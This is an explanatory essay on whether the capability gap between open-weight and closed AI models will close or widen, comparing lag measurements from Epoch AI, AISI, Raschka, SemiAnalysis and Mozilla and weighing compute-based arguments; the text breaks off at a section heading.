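# Will the capability gap between open-weight and closed AI models close or widen?

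## What the gap is and where it stands in late 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, retrain it for a special purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own product or programming interface, or through a cloud partner. The best closed models have usually been more capable than the best open-weight ones, and forecasters disagree about whether this capability gap will close, hold steady or widen.

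Whether the gap closes or widens affects what AI companies can charge for their models, and it also matters for security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available to everyone, without the same safeguards.

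An open-weight model has downloadable weights, but not necessarily an open licence or public training data and code. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened the programming interface for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but held back the weights. The model was therefore closed at first, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page by a firm that tests models, listed it as proprietary. It became open-weight twelve days later, on 4 November, when Moonshot put the weights on the sharing site Hugging Face under a licence of its own. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it to others as a service and bills more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

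Several Chinese developers lead the open-weight field, including Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken several models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights have been public since 1 December, leads the American open-weight models. Three American companies make the leading closed models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Open and closed models now overlap on some rankings. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was higher than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (53 each) but lower than Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Some companies make both open-weight and closed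 models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba, which releases the weights of many of its Qwen models, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its API.

### Months behind and points behind

There are two measures of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The lag is how many months ago the closed frontier, meaning the best closed model available to the public at the time, was at the level of today's best open-weight model. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same day. Measuring it requires a common scale, and most scales combine many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The scale that comes up most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

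The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between May 2024 and the first five months of 2026, the lag more than halved while the score gap more than doubled. DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, came out in May 2024 with an ECI score of 125, one point below GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Epoch AI counts that as a tie because the difference is within the noise. On a strict reading, DeepSeek-V2 had not quite matched GPT-4, so the lag was slightly more than 14 months. The best closed model that month, GPT-4o, scored 128, which put the score gap at about three points. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at six months on the strict reading and the average score gap at 8 points.

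The frontier has sped up. For a year after GPT-4, hardly any model scored higher on the ECI, so a small shortfall in points meant a lag of many months. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An 8-point shortfall takes 16 months to make up at 6 points a year, but only about seven months at 14.

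A forecast that the gap will "widen" needs a unit, such as months or benchmark points. If the frontier speeds up and open developers stay four months behind it, the gap grows in points but not in months. Months are the right unit for a security agency that wants to know how long it has. A customer choosing between an open and a closed model today cares about points, and even more about what they mean for actual work.

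Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, measured AI models' time horizons on cyberattack tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models' horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so at any given time the best open model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

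### Why the lag can be read only backwards

An open-weight model's lag behind a closed model can be measured only after it catches up. OpenAI released o1-preview, which passed new score thresholds on several benchmarks, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, passed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the same 130-day lag for R1, based on a single combined index.

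The threshold method comes from a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. They recorded each lag under the release date of that open-weight model.

Dating each gap by the closed model's release would bias the average. Of the closed models released this autumn, only those that open models matched quickly have a measurable gap so far. The average would leave out those not yet matched, so the most recent gaps would look short whatever the true trend.

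Avoiding that bias means that every measurement describes the past. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on the index that Raschka uses, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Open-weight models could take three months or a year to reach 368, and today's lag cannot settle which. In AISI's July analysis, the best open-weight model matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. But in April 2026, two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever observed, and AISI says its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

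Running clocks also make the daily figure rise by one day each day until the next strong open-weight release lowers it. On the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

### The readings

Epoch AI provides two further measurements. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of the ECI for cyber capabilities. *Open-weight models* reports a September 2026 test of how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In the table, a private benchmark is one with unpublished questions, so developers cannot easily train models to answer them.

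| Date | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding; 90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the strict reading); 8 points |
| Mid-2026 | 17-benchmark comparison: nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Mid-2026 | 17-benchmark comparison: eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
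| July 2026 | AISI: short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI: long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: furniture assembly, visual reasoning | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry: cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka: Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days; 31 points |
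| 3 December 2026 | Raschka: the same index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days; 45 points |

(Points on the ECI and on the Progress Index are different units, so 31 is not four times as bad as 8.)

Estimates of the gap range from three months to ten, and much of that spread depends on whether developers can see the test. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag on private benchmarks is almost twice the lag on public ones. Epoch AI says its own estimate of four months may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder towards the public ones. It also notes that closed labs do not always release their most capable models, and unreleased models are not counted in the frontier.

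The private figures have faults too, but these mostly make the gap look larger than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had access to some of the material in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that counts as private, which may have helped closed models. Ten months is therefore probably too high an estimate of the gap, and three or four months is probably too low for work unlike any public benchmark.

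The gap also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short AISI tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. But it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with some 20 machines. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulated networks and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

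Part of the gap on cyber tasks may now be deliberate. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and that the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Such a model can be three months behind closed models on a general index and much further behind on cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, already trailed by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested it on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser.

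Epoch AI's four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule for ties. Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the estimated gap rises to six months for the same models and tests.

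The gap between open-weight and closed models is often confused with the gap between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. But the best open-weight model has not always been Chinese. In the summer of 2024 it was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed model on the ECI until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September.

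The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is closing or widening. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both the public and the private benchmarks. The two sets share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. AISI found the reverse on cyber tasks, where the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. Raschka's figures for lag at release do not show a rise since R1 either: 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, these are only a few flagship models, and Ergo, at 175 days, is a recent exception. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four, but four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, and Epoch changed its averaging method in between.

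Because the recent record is unsettled, forecasters rely on arguments about causes, and they make three competing forecasts. The first is that the gap will widen, chiefly because the cost of staying at the frontier is rising beyond what open developers can pay. The second is that open developers will keep catching up at least as fast as they do now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility by comparing open and closed models era by era. The third is that all models will converge, because each round of frontier spending buys less improvement than the one before.

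## The case that the gap will widen

Forecasters who expect the gap to widen base their argument on computing power, or compute. More compute has generally produced better models, and most open developers have far less of it than the leading closed labs. Anson Ho sets out the argument most fully in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He thinks that a lab with around a tenth of a frontier lab's compute, which he calls "compute-poor", probably cannot make up the difference by using what it has more efficiently.

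### Three ways to make up for less compute

A compute-poor lab can invent better methods than its richer rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Ho judges each option by whether it helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both double their efficiency with the same trick, the richer lab keeps its tenfold advantage.

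Invention is the only one of the three that could put a lab with little compute in the lead, and Ho grants that scarcity encourages it. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a low-compute form of reinforcement learning that grades each of a model's answers against the average for a group of answers to the same question. A frontier lab may be more cautious, because a risky idea that fails in a huge training run wastes more money. But AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger training runs.

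The richer labs can also pay more for talent. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. Ho concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, but he still considers it significant that compute-rich labs made them.

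Copying is faster than inventing, partly because a lab that knows something can be done will put more effort into doing it. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a rival with about half the compute. The rival scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

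Ho doubts that copying can offset a tenfold difference, for three reasons. First, a lab that learned a rival's whole recipe on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving. Second, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what works by copying. Third, closed labs copy too, and developers who publish their models are the easiest to copy.

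Ho takes distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, most seriously as a way for labs with less compute to catch up. He guesses, with low confidence, that it makes such a lab's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold difference in compute without closing it.

He cautions that his evidence is limited and that he cannot rule out a compute-poor lab competing at the frontier, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. He also points out that a developer can be open without being compute-poor. If a developer with frontier-level compute released its best weights, the gap could close immediately.

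### From a lasting gap to a widening one

Ho's three points show why the gap might last, but a lasting gap does not have to grow. Suppose the frontier's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data, grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth as much is then a year behind. If distillation makes its compute go three times further, it is short by a factor of 3.3 and about six months behind. In general:

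lag in years = log(*r* / *e*) / log(*g*)

Here *r* is how many times more compute the closed lab has, *e* is how many times more efficiently the open lab uses its compute, and *g* is the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows each year. If all three stay constant, so does the lag, however large *r* is. The lag grows only if the closed lab's compute advantage (*r*) increases, the open lab's efficiency advantage (*e*) shrinks, or the frontier's growth (*g*) slows.

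Ho thinks the difference in compute may well increase. American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale, while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. He thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Beyond that he is less sure, because Chinese labs may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or get better ones from domestic manufacturers.

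### What open developers say

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, supports open models, but in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he expects American closed labs "to clearly draw ahead". He predicts that open labs will still keep pace on well-established benchmarks, because they have plenty of talent and enough compute to do so.

These two bets are compatible because Lambert thinks benchmarks miss part of what closed models do well. He finds closed models more robust than open models with similar scores. He expects closed models to dominate wherever a user keeps bringing new problems, as an office worker does with an assistant, and open models to gain ground in repetitive automated tasks. Closed labs also learn from the many people who use their coding tools at work, and he calls this the first clear technical area where they can dominate. In *Reading today's open-closed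 performance gap* (2026), Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number for the gap doesn't show which capabilities they have caught up on.

If Lambert is right, the gap could widen in practical work while the public indices show no change. That makes his forecast hard to test, though he acknowledges being surprised that the top closed models had not already increased their lead, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research.

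Some Chinese developers have made similar statements about their own position. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from December 2025, states that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening", because closed models have been improving at a much steeper rate. DeepSeek gives three causes:

- Most open models use a standard attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the others), which is slow on long texts.
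- Open developers spend too little compute on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text.
- Open models are worse at following instructions and handling unfamiliar situations when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools.

A lab can address all three without matching a rival's total compute, and DeepSeek says its new model does. The company reduced the compute that attention needs, raised post-training compute to more than 10% of pre-training compute, and generated over 1,800 practice environments for agents. The report therefore describes a widening gap but also presents a model that narrows it.

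DeepSeek had a commercial reason to describe a problem that its product solves, and its claim that it matched GPT-5 looks overstated. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 145 on the ECI, five points below GPT-5 and nine below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two weeks earlier. DeepSeek's list of remaining weaknesses is more useful evidence, since it had no reason to exaggerate them. The model knows less about the world than the leading closed models, which DeepSeek attributes to less total training compute. It also needs longer chains of reasoning to produce equally good answers. On a set of competitive programming problems, a special version of the model scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro but wrote 77,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with Gemini's 22,000.

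Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, gave a similar warning at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that China's open releases might make people think its models had overtaken America's, but that "our gap might still be widening", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He was comparing China with the United States, so his remark is relevant to open models only because most of the leading ones are Chinese.

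Tang sounded more confident by June. He predicted that a Chinese model could match Claude Fable 5 before the end of the year (Shen, *Musk, Zhipu's Tang clash over GLM-5.2 rise*). Elon Musk had guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang answered that it "won't take that long" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tang was right on the index that Raschka uses, where Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by early November.

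Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, explained at the January conference how a difference in compute could compound. He estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China, and said that American labs put a huge amount of it into next-generation research while Alibaba needs most of its own to meet delivery commitments. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. That forecast is about taking the lead, so it would still be correct if a Chinese lab stayed three months behind for five years and the gap never widened.

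### Closed labs that use AI to speed up their research

A closed lab can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results. If this helps the lab build a better model sooner, that model can speed up the next round of research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The loop could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. Ho calls it a wildcard, since frontier companies can run more copies of the best models than their competitors can. Closed labs can also keep the resulting discoveries secret. Once a closed lab sells access to its model, an open developer can use the model for research too, so the closed lab's head start in quality may last only a few months. Its ability to run more copies is a longer-lasting advantage because it depends on compute. A lab with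 less compute can also test fewer of the models' ideas.

How far the gap would widen depends on how much research speeds up and how quickly the results spread. Suppose an open developer is four months behind a closed lab, which then doubles its pace of progress for a year. If the open developer continues at its old pace, it ends the year eight months behind, and the capability gap is four times as large. If it instead keeps copying each advance four months later, it stays four months behind, and the capability gap only doubles.

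Research has not yet sped up that much. Ho wrote in April 2026 that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected this to change within a few years. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, but it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. A model can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall speed, because the remaining work and the wait for experiments still take time.

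ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls it reasonable to predict that automated research will soon widen the American lead rapidly, but cautions that not everyone in China is focused on near-term economic and social benefits. Lambert's forecast does not seem to require an extreme version of the self-improvement loop. Lambert's October 2026 post on self-improvement is titled "I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence".

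### Models that closed labs hold back

Closed labs may have better models than the ones they sell. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang as saying that the gap may be widening because the United States has many unreleased models. In ChinaTalk's translation, his reason is instead that American models are mostly closed. The difference matters because outsiders can test a closed model that is on sale, but not an unreleased one.

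Holding a model back can widen the real gap because the lab can use the model for its own research in the meantime, while rivals cannot train on its outputs. Ho mentions the lack of access to outputs as a limit on distillation, and adds that a lab could get much the same result by offering the model only to selected customers.

The usual measurements would miss this because they count from a model's release. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the measured lag is three months although the open developer was nine months behind. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models, and Ho thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. But a constant delay shortens every measured lag by the same amount. It would support a forecast of widening only if closed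 labs were holding models back for longer than before, and they lose sales while they wait.

### The short lags of the past two years

Anyone who expects the gap to widen has to explain why open developers have stayed only a few months behind with so little compute. Reasoning models are the hardest case to explain. OpenAI, which has abundant compute, made the breakthrough, but DeepSeek soon matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many.

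In an even more lopsided comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute for its closed model Grok 4 as Moonshot used for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scores only two points higher on the ECI, which is within the margin of error. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Ho believes the model was inefficient for its size, but xAI would still have used far more compute than Moonshot even if the estimate were much too high.

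Ho suggests that the lag has stayed about the same because the overall difference in compute probably has too. This fits the formula above, in which a steady tenfold disadvantage can produce a steady six-month lag. He offers this only as a weak guess, because he has figures for training individual models but too few for labs' total compute. He also notes that labs were rushing to figure out reasoning during this period, and that reasoning improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. If open developers owe part of their recent record to that one advance, they may find the next few years harder.

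Open models lag closed ones by longer on private tests, which gives some support to Lambert's view that benchmarks overstate open models' abilities. But not all recent capability figures support him. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the best closed one on 1 September, a smaller gap than Epoch AI's average for early 2026. Mozilla also analysed time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, and found that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

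Lambert argues that money has not yet constrained open developers. In his view, the contest depends mainly on how long they can afford to keep following closed labs, and he expected Chinese open-weight labs to start struggling to raise money as early as late 2026. He thinks a funding shortage takes three to nine months to affect a lab's models, so the first effects would appear in 2027.

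## The case that the gap will stay short or shrink

Forecasters who expect the gap to stay short or shrink doubt that breakthroughs stay private for long, though they accept that closed labs have more compute and make most of them. In this fast-follower argument, a closed lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough, such as reasoning models. Other labs then work out what it did and reproduce it in their own models, which closes the gap until a closed lab makes the next breakthrough.

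Open developers may follow closed labs faster as a group than any of them could alone, because they can learn from each other's releases. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks new methods spread much faster among Chinese labs, which openly build on their peers' innovations, than in Silicon Valley, where researchers swap technical secrets with friends after work. The Chinese blog FuneralAI, in *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, argues that open releases have united every AI team outside the closed labs. But it notes that Chinese models with scores close to Claude Fable 5's appeared only after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and it describes the best of them as a full generation behind.

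New followers also keep arriving. Amazon shut its AGI lab in July 2026, and Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo "totally came out of nowhere" in December. Having more followers makes it more likely that one will follow quickly, although Ergo was almost six months behind.

### Three eras

In an analysis published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues tried to measure how long this cycle takes. They think it is a mistake to compare models from every year on one set of benchmarks, because developers work towards each new benchmark until the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. They therefore divide the record into three eras, use different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open developers took to match each era's first closed model.

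| Era | Benchmarks | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, among others | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agents, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
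| Agents, since 2025 | the same four | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

(The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B's in July 2024.)

The tests become harder and more like paid work with each era. The first era's tests cover school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. The reasoning era's tests cover competition mathematics and obscure expert questions, and the agent tests cover software engineering, web research and office work. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves and scaled the scores so that the best result in each era counts as 100.

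Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open developers need half as long to catch up in each new era, a trend they call "remarkably consistent". The opening gap has also shrunk. In the first era, Llama-2-70B, which they call the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9, which was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek-R1 started only 12.1 points behind.

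The halving depends heavily on which models they compare. The gap halved from 17 months to 8.5, but then fell by less than a third, to 6. They get closer to a halving with Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era because experts found it so reliable. But GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and open developers took longer to match it.

The first closing time is probably too long. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so another open model may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. DeepSeek-V2 came out two months before Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI counts it as level with GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the first closing time was shorter, closing times have fallen by less.

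The trend also disappears on a fixed scale. On the index that Raschka uses, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, so the lag grew between the first two eras. The figures for Llama, 17 months and 71 days, differ so much because Cloutier and colleagues counted back to the first closed model of the era, while Raschka counted back to the first closed model as good as Llama.

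The two analyses disagree about whether R1 caught up. Raschka's index puts R1 level with o1-preview after 4.3 months. In the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 fell short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025. If the original R1 counts as having caught up, closing times fell steeply from 17 months to 4.3, then rose slightly to 4.8–6 months.

Another problem is that the closing times measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, and the frontier has moved on by then. When the updated R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were already ahead of both. This matters more as closed labs release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues give the average interval between frontier releases as 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Divided by these intervals, the closing times come to about 2.4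 frontier releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third. Open developers now catch up in fewer months but not in fewer releases, though each release may now be a smaller step.

The shrinking initial gap is also weak evidence. Llama-2-70B and R1 each came out four to five months after the closed model they were compared with, so the timing is similar. But a 35.8-point gap on school mathematics and trivia can't be compared directly with a 12.1-point gap on competition mathematics, and two gaps are little evidence of a trend.

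Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their agent tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools, such as its coding program Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can build practice tasks that closely mimic a public test. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that labs cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

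They also consider whether closed labs only look slower now because they spend longer on safety testing before release. They point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited only 114 days before releasing Fable 5. That comparison covers just two releases, but it doesn't suggest that longer delays explain the short closing times.

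There is some outside support for the estimate of how long open-weight models took to catch up in the agent era. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk judges AI to have become good enough for much practical work with the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025. RedMonk judges that open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest, which is a lag of five to eight months. This is a judgement rather than a test result, and the same article places Kimi K3 only tenth on Vals Index v2, a ranking for practical agent tasks.

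The SemiAnalysis analysis is good evidence that open developers can match a new kind of closed model in well under a year, but poor evidence that they will need only half as long next time.

### Mozilla's doubling times

Mozilla estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which is another reason to expect the gap to shrink. It also puts open models 4.4 months behind. At the closed models' rate, that is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

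The estimate that open models would draw level in about eleven months comes from simple arithmetic on these figures and is not a forecast by Mozilla:

- Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling on closed models each month.
- At that rate they make up 0.8 of a doubling in 0.8 / 0.075 ≈ 11 months.

Mozilla's data run to 1 September 2026, so the lines would cross in the summer of 2027.

A small error in either rate would move that date a long way. If open models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months instead of 3.9, the crossing would take about 26 months. If they doubled every 5.5 months, the crossing would never happen. Estimating the open rate to within a few weeks would take many measurements, and few exist. Mozilla uses METR's measurements, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model long after its release or skip it. With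 so few open models on the chart, one unusually strong or weak result near either end can tilt the trend line.

Each point is also an estimate, which METR takes from a curve fitted to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. Mozilla fitted its trend lines to these estimates and calls its computation a "simplified reproduction".

Even an accurate growth rate would not justify extending the trend until open models catch up with closed ones. If open models improve faster because their developers are copying known advances, their progress should slow as fewer advances remain to copy. Similar extrapolations have failed. Dborin predicted the day open models would reach the frontier in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

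Mozilla also advocates for open models. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When Mozilla announced the first edition in July 2026, it claimed open models were "no longer playing catch-up".

Mozilla's own numbers look more like a cycle. Business Standard reports that the first edition put closed models 8.04 points ahead in January 2024, 0.5 points ahead that August and almost level with open ones in February 2025, after the release of R1. The lead then grew to 3.3 points. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) identifies these as points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The September edition no longer claims the race is over and says the gap "resets every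 release cycle".

On 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index. Later that month, Tom's Hardware reported a nine-point gap, with the closed Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and the open Kimi K3 at 44. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the two gaps are not comparable, but either a new closed model or a harder test can reopen a gap that had nearly closed.

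Mozilla also assumes that someone else hosts the model when it puts the lag at about four months. The best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

### Perpetual catch-up

The case for a short gap doesn't depend on the gap shrinking. In February 2026, Lambert described open models as in "perpetual catch-up", about six months behind closed ones, and saw no sign that the gap was shrinking. Every four to six months, he wrote, a new open model causes excitement because it seems closer to the frontier than any before it. But the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open developers always have something left to match. He considered a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely future.

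The long series of lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?* fits this picture fairly well. It covers the 23 open models that set a new open-weight record on Artificial Analysis' index. Their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and the latest, for GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months. The extremes give some support to the view that the gap will shrink, since the longest lag was for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, and the shortest was for its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag has grown since R1.

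Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding. Developers can train on the huge amount of public code on GitHub, and a program can check whether a model's code works. Mozilla's September figures are mostly consistent with this. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and entered a ranking for website code in first place. On professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider still on very long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in knowledge work and long documents are bigger.

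Lambert thinks open models could take the lead only if their developers made a fundamental innovation, such as a way to cut training costs a hundredfold or to combine expert models from different labs. He doesn't think faster copying would be enough. By mid-2026 he had moved towards the view that the gap will widen.

The lags of autumn 2026 are shorter than his range, at least on public indices. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, less than the three months that Anson Ho thinks a lab would need to train a model from a rival's full recipe. So Moonshot probably started work on it before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Lags can be this short while open and closed labs pursue the same known methods. After the next breakthrough, open developers will first have to work out what the closed lab did, so the lag should rise again before it falls.

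## The case that all models converge because returns diminish

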